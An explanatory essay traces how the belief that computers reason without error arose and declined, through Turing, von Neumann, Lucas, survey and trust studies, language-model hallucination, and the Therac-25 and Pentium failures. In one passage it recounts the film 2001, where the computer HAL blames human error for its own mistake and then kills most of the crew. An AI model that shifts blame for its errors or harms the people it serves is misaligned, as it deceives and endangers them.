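# The decline of the belief that machines are infallible reasoners

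## What would it mean for a machine to reason without error?

Many people once assumed that computers, unlike people, do not make mistakes in reasoning. If a bank's computer and a customer disagreed, for example, they assumed the customer was wrong. The belief also appears in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), including writing about self-improving AI, which redesigns itself or builds better successors that may then do the same. This process could run through many steps that nobody checks, so it matters whether each step is free of mistakes or only better than a person would manage. The same question arises in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them. An argument about an AI that never errs may not apply to one that errs less often than people do.

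Software failures, and later chatbots that confidently state falsehoods, weakened the belief that machines are infallible reasoners. But several founders of the field never thought machines infallible, and programs that check mathematical proofs line by line have given part of the belief new support. The belief is also ambiguous, because "computers don't make mistakes" can mean three quite different things.

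### Execution, validity and truth

The weakest claim is that the machine executes its instructions exactly. A program is a list of these instructions, and a computer works through it one small operation at a time, such as adding two stored numbers or jumping to a different instruction if some value is zero. A stronger claim is that the machine's reasoning is valid, meaning that its conclusions follow from its premises. The strongest claim is that its conclusions about the world are true and the actions it bases on them are rational.

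Suppose a shopkeeper owes three suppliers £120, £340 and £95, but types the second figure as 430. The computer adds the entries and prints £645. It has executed its program exactly, and the total follows from the figures entered, but the shopkeeper actually owes £555.

Exact execution does not guarantee valid reasoning either. If a programmer had carelessly written an instruction to skip the last row, the machine would have skipped it every time and printed a total that does not follow from the entries. A machine can also reach a true conclusion through a bad inference. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) discusses an image classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the colour of the background, because the wolves in its training pictures often stood in snow. It could score well on similar pictures without relying on how the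 animals looked.

Even exact execution takes engineering work. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that stored and transmitted bits get lost or flipped all the time. Only error correction lets everyone else treat a computer as if it always did the same thing. A hardware fault occurs when a physical failure gets past error correction and makes the computer depart from its program.

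### Turing's two kinds of error

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing, addressed the claim that "machines cannot make mistakes". Making mistakes was on a list of things that people said no machine would ever do, along with telling right from wrong and falling in love. The paper proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a human being. The objection was that the interrogator could identify the machine by setting a few sums, because its answers would be too accurate. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the test would make mistakes on purpose. In a sample exchange earlier in the paper, the player spends thirty seconds adding 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

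Turing thought the objection confused two kinds of mistake. Errors of functioning, which are the hardware faults just described, occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers like to ignore these errors, so they discuss "abstract machines", which are mathematical fictions and cannot break down. Turing agreed that abstract machines never make mistakes, but this is true only because their definition rules out errors of functioning.

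Errors of conclusion arise only once somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that types a false equation or English sentence has committed an error of conclusion, even if all its parts are working well. Turing saw "no reason at all" to think machines could not make such errors. A machine might type "0 = 1" repeatedly. In a less contrived case, it might draw conclusions by scientific induction, generalising from the cases it has observed, and any such method will sometimes lead to a false result.

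### Program errors, and programs nobody wrote

Much of what people call computer error comes from mistakes in the program, rather than from broken parts or reasonable generalisations that happened to fail. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) follow a tiny program for computing factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24) from its specification, the precise statement of what it is supposed to do, down to the memory of the machine that runs it. One mistake they consider is adding where the program should multiply. The program then gives 11 as the factorial of 4 every time, on every computer, even though nothing has broken. They argue that such software cannot do the job its designers had in mind, yet may work perfectly well "for the unintended design".

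This is a program error, a fault in the instructions, which the computer carries out exactly. The false answer 11 is an error of conclusion on Turing's definition, but its cause deserves a separate name because it has a distinctive remedy, which is to compare the program with the specification, find the wrong instruction and correct it. An inductive method that reaches a false conclusion from misleading evidence may contain no wrong instruction. Buda and colleagues interpret Turing's errors of conclusion as failures in a program's design, which is narrower than Turing's definition.

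The difference matters most for neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large collection of numbers, which are set by a training procedure rather than written by hand. The procedure adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A computer executes a network's arithmetic much as it executes any other program. But Buda and colleagues observe that the trained model has no written specification of its own and has learned, from a limited set of examples, to approximate what its designers wanted. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. In Turing's terms, this is an error of conclusion. It generally involves no hardware fault,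 and often no one could identify a wrong line of code.

A formal proof, at the other extreme, is written so that every step follows from a fixed list of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes one standard format, a finite list of formulas. Each formula is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a single rule, which is that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". Checking such a list takes no insight, and programs called proof checkers, such as Lean, do it mechanically. A successful check shows that the last line follows from the axioms, but people have to judge whether that line means what its author intended.

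### The ideal reasoner

A proof checker deals with one argument at a time, but philosophers and economists often work with an ideal reasoner, which draws every valid inference from its beliefs and always acts on the result. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, described this idea in order to criticise it. An ideally rational agent takes every "apparently appropriate" action, meaning every action that, according to its own beliefs, would tend to satisfy its desires. In the most extreme version, it also believes every consequence of its beliefs.

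The word "apparently" matters because perfect reasoning would make a machine's inferences valid without ensuring that its conclusions were true. An ideal reasoner that starts from a false belief will reason flawlessly to false conclusions, as the shopkeeper's computer did, and act on them.

No finite machine can be an ideal reasoner. The simplest reason is that every belief has infinitely many consequences. An ideal reasoner that knew the axioms of arithmetic would also have to know every theorem that follows from them. Turing called it a fallacy to assume that all the consequences of a fact spring to mind with it. He thought the assumption was useful in its place but false, and that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to it. Any actual reasoner has a fixed limit on its memory and time, which Cherniak called the "finitary predicament." Even a creature with the resources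 of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would have these limits.

The limits also apply to finite problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells Cherniak's example of someone who wants to be sure that 140 independent beliefs do not contradict one another. There are 2¹⁴⁰ ways of marking 140 statements true or false, and an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all. (The article calls these combinations pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.) Other methods are often much faster than checking every combination, but no known method is fast in every case.

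The logician Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can decide the validity of every formula in a richer logic that includes "all" and "some". A program can search through proofs and eventually confirm any valid formula, but it will search forever on some invalid ones. Turing had a similar result about machines with unlimited storage. Each such machine will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or never answer them. He added that nobody had shown humans to be free of such limits.

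Cherniak proposed minimal rationality instead, which requires an agent to make some but not all of the sound and useful inferences open to it. Every person meets that standard, and presumably so would any AI worth worrying about. An AI could far exceed this standard, reasoning much better than any human being, and still miss most of what follows from its beliefs.

### The arithmetic of long reasoning

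A small error rate matters more the longer the reasoning is. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% reliability per step, 1,000 steps all succeed about 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the chance of completing a task without error falls to s after roughly ln s / ln p steps. When p is close to 1, cutting the error rate tenfold makes this length about ten times greater.

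| Errors per step | Chance that 1,000 steps all succeed | Steps before a clean run is no better than even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | about 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 690 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | about 69,000 |

Very long chains of reasoning require a very low error rate at each step. To have a 99% chance of completing a billion steps without error, a machine needs an error rate of about one in a hundred billion per step.

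A reasoner that makes mistakes can in principle be part of a process that almost never makes them, if each step is checked. Suppose a checker catches 99% of errors, never rejects a correct step, and sends each faulty step back for another try. An error then gets through about once in 100,000 steps, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 37% to about 99%. A billion steps would still contain about 10,000 errors. Four such checks in a row, each catching 99% of what the others miss, would bring the rate down to the required one in a hundred billion.

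Meyerson and colleagues did something like this with a language model, using votes in place of a checker. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved between pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their small model got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so it had practically no chance of completing the puzzle without error unaided. They asked for a single move in each call to the model, supplying the current position and the strategy, and collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. The system made every move correctly. This is an impressive result about carrying out a plan, but the researchers supplied the plan and divided the problem into steps small enough for the right answer to be the most likely one.

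All these calculations assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster in a few runs, the formula is too pessimistic, because an average of one error per thousand steps is compatible with 999 perfect runs and one that is wrong at every step. For checks and votes, clustered errors make the calculations too optimistic. A checker that shares the reasoner's blind spots may catch 99% of errors on average but almost none of a particular kind. Meyerson and colleagues found a mild form of this problem. When they counted long, rambling answers, wrong votes fell on the same move more often than chance would predict, and they began discarding any answer that was too long or badly formatted.

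The formula also assumes that reliability stays constant and that mistakes are never corrected. Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running total and found that accuracy fell as the task went on, even when the record of earlier turns was entirely correct. Accuracy fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in that record, except in models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

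Repair also looks unreliable. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps. The original fault typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake was already in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and a sample of only failures cannot show how often agents catch their own errors. Still, these results give reason to doubt that an agent reviewing its own work, or a close copy's, would be the independent 99% checker assumed in the calculation. Much the same doubt applies to a self-improving AI that inspects its own redesign.

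## Who has believed that computers do not make mistakes?

Few designers of the first computers thought an intelligent machine would be free of error. The belief had more support among the public and among philosophers who pictured a machine as a system of formal logic. But surveys from the 1970s suggest that the version most people accepted was the weakest, that the machine carries out its instructions exactly.

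### Turing's case for fallible machines

In February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer that Britain's National Physical Laboratory was designing. The lecture's best-known line, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, is "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

The line ended a short argument about the limits of logic. Because of results like Church's, a machine that has to sort formulas into provable and unprovable without ever being wrong must sometimes fail to answer. Turing considered the objection that a human mathematician would do better by searching for new methods until one of them settled the question. He asked that machines be treated as fairly as mathematicians, who blunder when they try out new methods and whose colleagues overlook the blunders and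 give them another chance. A machine could also answer every time if people tolerated some wrong answers. The theorems restrict only a machine that must never be wrong, and they leave open how much intelligence a machine could show if it were allowed to make mistakes.

A machine can solve more problems if it is allowed to give wrong answers and later correct them. For example, to determine whether a formula is provable, a machine can first output "no" and then search through all possible proofs. If it finds a proof of the formula, it changes its answer to "yes". Its final answer is right for every formula, because the search eventually reaches any proof that exists. A machine that cannot change its first answer cannot do this. The drawback is that nobody can tell whether a "no" is final, because the search might still find a proof. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold each worked out the theory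 of such trial-and-error machines in 1965.

In the lecture, Turing also imagined a machine that could modify its own instructions. After a while the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, yet the machine might still produce the desired results, and much more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more by his own work. Until then, he said, people had given computers only jobs that the user fully understood in principle. Someone who runs a self-modifying machine no longer has that understanding, and so loses one of the main reasons to expect the machine to be right.

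Turing expected computers to be accurate at arithmetic, but he denied that an intelligent one would always reach true conclusions. In his 1947 lecture, he pointed out that a digital machine can work to any desired number of digits, and that more digits require only a little more equipment, not finer machining or tighter temperature control. In his 1950 paper, he assumed that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

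There was also a practical reason for accepting errors. In a 1952 discussion, which Jack Copeland quotes in an introduction to the 1950 paper, the mathematician Max Newman said that a routine that found the best chess move by complete analysis would take an hour or two to write but thousands of millions of years to run. Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty lay in this question of time. A chess program that answers within the hour has to judge positions it has not analysed to the end, and some of its judgements will be wrong.

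### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann was concerned with hardware faults. In 1945 he wrote the first description of the basic architecture of modern computers, when computers depended on thousands of vacuum tubes that often failed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), based on lectures from 1952, he treated error as essential to how a machine works and asked how reliable a machine could be if every part of it sometimes failed.

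One of his methods was to run three copies of a computation and take the majority answer. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. But the part that counts the votes is unreliable too. If it reverses the result with probability ε, the chance of a wrong output is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the copies are wrong 5% of the time and the vote-counter is wrong 1% of the time, the output is wrong about 1.7% of the time. Repeating the vote at every stage limits errors through a computation of any length, provided the vote-counter's error rate, ε, is below one in six. Above that threshold, the chance of a wrong output approaches 50%.

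The output of a single vote-counter can never be more reliable than the vote-counter itself. Von Neumann addressed this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and taking the signal to be whatever nearly all of them carried. He calculated that if the parts failed once in 200 operations, bundles of 1,000 wires would still give a failure rate of 2.7%, but bundles of 10,000 would reduce it to about 1.6 in ten billion.

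This is the same idea as the voting scheme that Meyerson and colleagues applied to the Towers of Hanoi, and both work only if the errors are largely independent. This scheme also gives no protection against program errors, because ten thousand wires would carry the result of a wrong instruction as reliably as the result of a right one.

### Logic as a model of thought

Much of early AI research took logic as its model. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Conjoined Twins* (2023), writes that the field came to treat intelligence as formal reasoning, and reasoning as search. An early example was the Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon designed in 1955 to prove theorems of logic. It treated possible sequences of steps as the branches of a tree and used rules of thumb to discard the unpromising ones. The rules of thumb could make it miss a proof, but it could not accept a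 false one because every step had to follow the rules of the logic.

John McCarthy, who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 research proposal, wanted to extend this kind of reasoning to everyday life. *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) described a program that would store its knowledge as logical sentences and deduce what to do from them. In McCarthy's example, the program is given the facts that a person is at a desk, that the person's car is at home, and that one can walk to the car and drive to the airport. From these it deduces a plan for getting to the airport. The plan follows validly from the premises, but it will fail if the car has a flat battery. McCarthy, the leading advocate of logic in AI, came to think that ordinary deduction was not enough. In 1980 he published a method called circumscription, which lets a program assume that nothing is abnormal unless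 it has information to the contrary. A program that uses this method will sometimes draw false conclusions and have to withdraw them when it receives more information.

Marvin Minsky founded what became the MIT AI Lab with McCarthy, and had experimented with neural networks before turning to symbolic methods. *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) proposed that people understand a situation by recalling a "frame", a stored outline of a typical case with default details that they can replace. For example, someone who hears about a child's birthday party assumes there was a cake until told otherwise.

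In an appendix, Minsky attacked logic as a model of thought. In standard logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so new information about the party could not cancel the expectation of a cake. Minsky also objected to the demand for consistency. Most everyday knowledge is only roughly true, and rough truths produce contradictions if a program applies them without restraint. For example, if one place is near a second and the second is near a third, the first is usually near the third. A program that applied this rule a few hundred times in a row could conclude that London is near Edinburgh. Removing every such rule would restore consistency but leave little useful knowledge. Minsky concluded that consistency was probably not desirable in a model of the mind, because consistent systems were likely to be too weak.

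Haigh reports that Newell and Simon's logic-based techniques worked startlingly well on textbook theorems but gave disappointing results when researchers applied them elsewhere. Theorems suited these techniques because the premises are fixed and have no exceptions.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas assumed that machines are consistent in order to argue that they are inferior to people. His *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, usually called G, for any formal system that has mechanically checkable axioms and is rich enough for basic arithmetic. G is true exactly if the system contains no proof of it. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

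Lucas then argued that a machine that produces mathematical statements is equivalent to such a system. Its starting assumptions are the axioms, and its permitted operations are the rules of inference. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, but the machine can never produce G, so the two are not equivalent. Because the same reasoning applies to any machine, Lucas concluded that no machine could be an adequate model of the mind.

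Turing had in effect answered this argument before Lucas published it. Gödel's theorem applies to consistent systems, and a machine that sometimes asserts falsehoods may not be consistent. In 1950 Turing considered a similar objection, that any given machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all. He agreed that people feel superior when they catch a machine in such an error, but thought they gave too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased about it.

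Lucas anticipated an objection based on error, and he distinguished fallible reasoners from inconsistent ones. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would produce 2 + 2 = 5 as readily as 2 + 2 = 4. People instead treat a contradiction as a mistake and try to correct it, and Lucas compared their lapses to the occasional malfunctions of a machine. He argued that a machine that made errors and corrected them would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

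That last step looks wrong, or at least too quick. The trial-and-error procedure described above is fallible and corrects itself. In some logics, no formal system could list exactly the formulas for which it goes on answering "no" forever. Lucas would need a further argument to apply the theorem to such a machine.

Putnam had raised a different objection in 1960, and it applies even to a machine that never errs. Gödel's reasoning shows a person only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. The system can usually prove this too. A person may be unable to tell whether a system as complicated as a thinking machine is consistent.

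Lucas made consistency part of his definition of a machine, much as the philosophers whom Turing criticised had defined machines as incapable of breaking down. Lucas did not claim that real computers never go wrong.

### What the public believed

Some people had exaggerated ideas about calculating machines long before electronic computers existed. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, recalled in his 1864 memoirs that members of Parliament had twice asked him whether the machine would give the right answers if someone put in the wrong figures. He wrote that he could not understand the confusion of ideas behind such a question.

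Systematic evidence begins with a survey of about 3,000 American adults, carried out for IBM in 1963 and reported in Robert Lee's *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (1970). Respondents said whether they agreed with various statements, including one that computers were extremely accurate and exact. Lee found that the answers reflected two broad attitudes, which the psychologist Grant Noble summarises as viewing the computer as an instrument of human purposes and viewing it as a relatively autonomous entity. When a researcher named Morrison repeated the study with Australian university students in 1983, a cluster of negative attitudes accounted for more of the variation in their answers than any other factor. The cluster included fears about computers' reliability, unemployment and loss of control. The students therefore differed most over these fears, but the result does not show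 that most of them were afraid.

The Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports a June 1971 survey that used some of the same statements in interviews with 1,030 people across Canada. Forty-five per cent agreed that computers were "extremely accurate and exact", and 45% disagreed. The centre found this surprising, because 64% said they had not experienced any computer errors and only 29% said they had. Sixty per cent thought of the computer as a very efficient mathematical machine, but only 7% thought it more intelligent than the average person.

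Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) asked about mistakes more directly. The magazine collected answers from 843 people in the United States and Germany between February and July 1975. The table shows these results beside the Canadian ones.

| Survey and respondents | Statement | Agree | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Survey Research Centre, 1,030 Canadians | Computers are extremely accurate and exact | 45% | 45% |
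| Same | Computers can cause serious errors because they ignore human factors | 69% | 19% |
| Same | Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35% | 50% |
| Creative Computing, 300 adults | Programmers and operators make mistakes, but computers are mostly error free | 67% | 19% |
| Same, 543 young people | Same | 72% | 13% |
| Same, 300 adults | Computers make mistakes at least 10% of the time | 10% | 77% |
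| Same, 543 young people | Same | 10% | 60% |

About seven in ten of the magazine's respondents thought that people make the mistakes and computers mostly do not. The magazine marked this as the correct answer, and it was correct about execution, since hardware faults were already rare compared with mistakes in programs and data. But respondents could agree with the statement without believing that a computer's output, such as an electricity bill, was reliable.

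The magazine's sample also represented the public poorly. Creative Computing had asked school classes to interview adults and send in the totals, but nearly two-thirds of the respondents in its table were young people. About a third of the respondents had training or experience with computers. Because the samples and the wording both differed, the gap between 45% in Canada and 67% in the magazine's survey is not evidence that faith in computers grew between 1971 and 1975.

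The other well-known survey of the period, by the American Federation of Information Processing Societies and *Time* magazine in 1971, is remembered more for its findings on computers and society. In the results that Creative Computing used for comparison, 54% of Americans agreed that computers dehumanise people by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed. Many people evidently thought an accurate machine could still treat them badly. The Canadian figures also suggest this, as 69% expected serious errors from machines that ignored human factors.

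The most famous statement of the belief comes from Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. HAL tells an interviewer that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake, and that they are all "foolproof and incapable of error". Later HAL predicts that part of the ship's antenna system will fail. The crew test the part and find nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL is mistaken. HAL blames human error, which it says has always been the cause of such problems, and then kills all but one of the crew.

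The film is better evidence that audiences recognised the belief than that they shared it, since the plot depends on HAL's claim being false. HAL's excuse resembles the statement that most of the magazine's respondents accepted seven years later. The same assumption also affected the law of England and Wales, which came to presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary.

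### What happens when people see a machine err

Surveys record what people say about computers in general. Psychologists have also tested how people treat a particular machine's advice and how they respond when that advice turns out to be wrong.

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues ran a series of experiments at Cameron University in Oklahoma in which students judged whether slides of terrain from a nearby army base contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had help from an automated detector, and others believed their help came from another person. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002) reports three experiments with nearly 275 students. Participants rated the automated aid more favourably than the human one, but when they had to decide whose answers to rely on, they were more likely to reject a useful machine than a useful person. The researchers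 suggested that people start with a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that a machine will work almost flawlessly. The machine's errors then stand out because they violate this expectation, whereas people expect each other to make occasional mistakes.

Their follow-up, *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), found that participants at first considered the detector trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable one. Trust recovered when the researchers explained why the detector might go wrong, even if the detector did not deserve it.

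Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found a similar loss of confidence in statistical forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) reports five studies. In some, participants predicted business students' performance from their applications. In others, they estimated how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants could earn money for accuracy and had to choose whether the payment would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Only some of them saw how the model performed before choosing.

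People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. In the airline task, the human forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's. People also lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

An expectation of perfection could explain this, but so could a more reasonable belief. Participants tended to think that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. A conventional program with a fault repeats it every time, like the factorial program that always gives 11. Someone who knows this has some reason to take a machine's mistake more seriously than a person's. Rejecting the model was still the wrong decision in these studies, because its overall record was better.

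Other researchers found that people prefer advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice. The measure is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Weight on advice measures how far people revise a guess toward the advice they receive, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, all received the same estimate of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. Some believed the estimate came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from other people. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. At these averages, a participant who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149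 on other people's.

The two results are compatible. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants were also fairly willing to use the model before they saw it perform. The studies suggest that many people trust an unfamiliar machine more than a person but quickly lose that trust when the machine errs. But neither number in Logg's experiment is close to 1. On average, people gave their own first guess more weight than the algorithm's answer, so they did not treat the algorithm as infallible.

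People sometimes keep trusting a machine after seeing it make an error. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room. The robot performed badly on the way for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and all 26 followed the robot instead of leaving by the door they had come in through. People under pressure may follow a machine simply because it appears to have been put there to guide them.

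### Accepting wrong answers from language models

Language models give people far more opportunities to see a computer make mistakes, and the companies that provide them usually warn users that the answers may be wrong. Few users can sincerely believe that these systems are infallible, even if they do not check the answers.

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. 46% said they were willing to trust AI systems. Yet among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. In Britain, BBC research from the same year found that just over a third of adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to summarise the news accurately.

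Experiments help explain why people who distrust AI in general may accept a particular answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to test questions and its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although those answers were no more accurate. Participants overestimated the accuracy less when the researchers reworded the explanations to express doubt wherever the model's calculated probabilities were low.

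Sunnie Kim and colleagues found something similar in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 participants. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Even readers who don't know the subject can notice a contradiction, but they get no such warning when a wrong answer comes with a smooth explanation.

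In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave measured the harm of accepting wrong answers. They gave 1,372 participants puzzles that tempt people into a quick mistake. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. They consulted it on more than half of the puzzles.

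In the first of three experiments, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 points when they were wrong, compared with working unaided. Using the assistant also made participants more confident, even when its answers had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their performance, but wrong advice still made it worse.

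These participants did not necessarily think the assistant was infallible. Someone who expects it to be right nine times out of ten and finds the puzzles tedious may sensibly decide not to check its answers. But the wrong answers still get through, and people can use a system as though it were infallible even when they believe it is far from it.

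## What did software failures show?

Four well-documented failures show how trusted computers came to produce wrong results: the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in the 1980s, a division error in Intel's Pentium chip in 1994, the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, and false shortfalls in the accounts of British post offices from 1999 onwards. Only the Pentium got its arithmetic wrong. In the other cases the computers largely followed their programs, and the problem was the instructions, an assumption that no longer held, or how much people trusted the output.

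### Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. It produced X-rays by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor back to correct the entry, then pressed return to move through the remaining fields. The screen showed the settings as verified and the beam as ready. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a pause that indicated a low-priority problem. According to the display, the patient had received 6 of the 202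 units of radiation the operator had requested.

The machine often paused, and until then the pauses had only been inconvenient, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst came. He died five months later. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000.

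The cause was a timing fault. Once the operator had filled in the form, one part of the program looked up the beam settings for the chosen mode and began to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program was supposed to check for edits during this time. But it set the magnets one at a time, with a delay for each, and at the end of the first delay it cleared the flag that made it check. If the operator changed "x" to "e" during a later delay, the new mode appeared on the screen and another part of the program moved the turntable to match, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The software apparently never checked whether the turntable position matched the beam settings. The fault appeared only when someone edited quickly, as practised operators do.

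AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and one of them reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The company suggested an electrical problem, but an independent engineering firm found none. The centre began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received an overdose that killed him within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them how fast to type.

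Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, tried to explain striped burns on a patient's hip, even X-raying her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL, the manufacturer of their radiation therapy machine, had told them that recent modifications made it safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, with such an improvement, the staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned.

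The Therac-25 case shows that a program can be wrong despite a long record of correct results. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same program error, but there it was only a nuisance because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the Therac-20's fuses blew whenever a new class of students began using it, and he traced this to their unusual ways of editing the settings. Leveson and Turner blamed the particular coding error less than the decision to rely on software for safety.

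### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. His computers gave different results, and he traced the discrepancy to a flaw in how Intel's new Pentium chip divided numbers. Intel's testers had found the flaw some months earlier, but the company had not told its customers.

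The Pentium used a fast form of long division. Someone dividing by hand estimates each digit by comparing the remainder with the divisor. The Pentium looked up each digit in a table built into the chip, using the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor. The possible digits were −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so a later negative digit could make up for one that was slightly too high. Some cells of the table held 0 where they should have held 2, and a division that reached one of them was left with a remainder too large for the later steps to correct.

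Intel said that an error in a script had left five entries out of the Pentium's division table. Ken Shirriff, who studied the chip's circuitry for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), found that 16 were missing because Intel's engineers had made a mathematical mistake when they defined the table. Only five of the 16 could cause a wrong answer.

Tim Coe, a chip designer at another company, found the most famous example. Nicely (2011) gives the correct value:

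4195835 ÷ 3145727 = 1.33382045 (to eight decimal places).

The Pentium divided 4195835 by 3145727 and gave 1.333739, which is wrong from the fourth decimal place. Multiplying that quotient by 3145727 should give back 4195835, but the result is about 256 too small.

Intel put the chance of an error at one in nine billion for random pairs of numbers, and estimated that an average user would meet one every 27,000 years. Coe objected that the numbers people divide are not random. In a comment that the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reproduces, he pointed out that the divisors most at risk were those just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27. Such numbers are common, since rounding often turns a 3 into something like 2.999999. The chip also treated 3145727 like a number just under 3, because it is one less than 3 × 2²⁰ and multiplying by a power of two does not change the leading bits that the table uses.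 At first Intel offered replacements only to customers it judged to need them, but it eventually exchanged the chip for anyone who asked.

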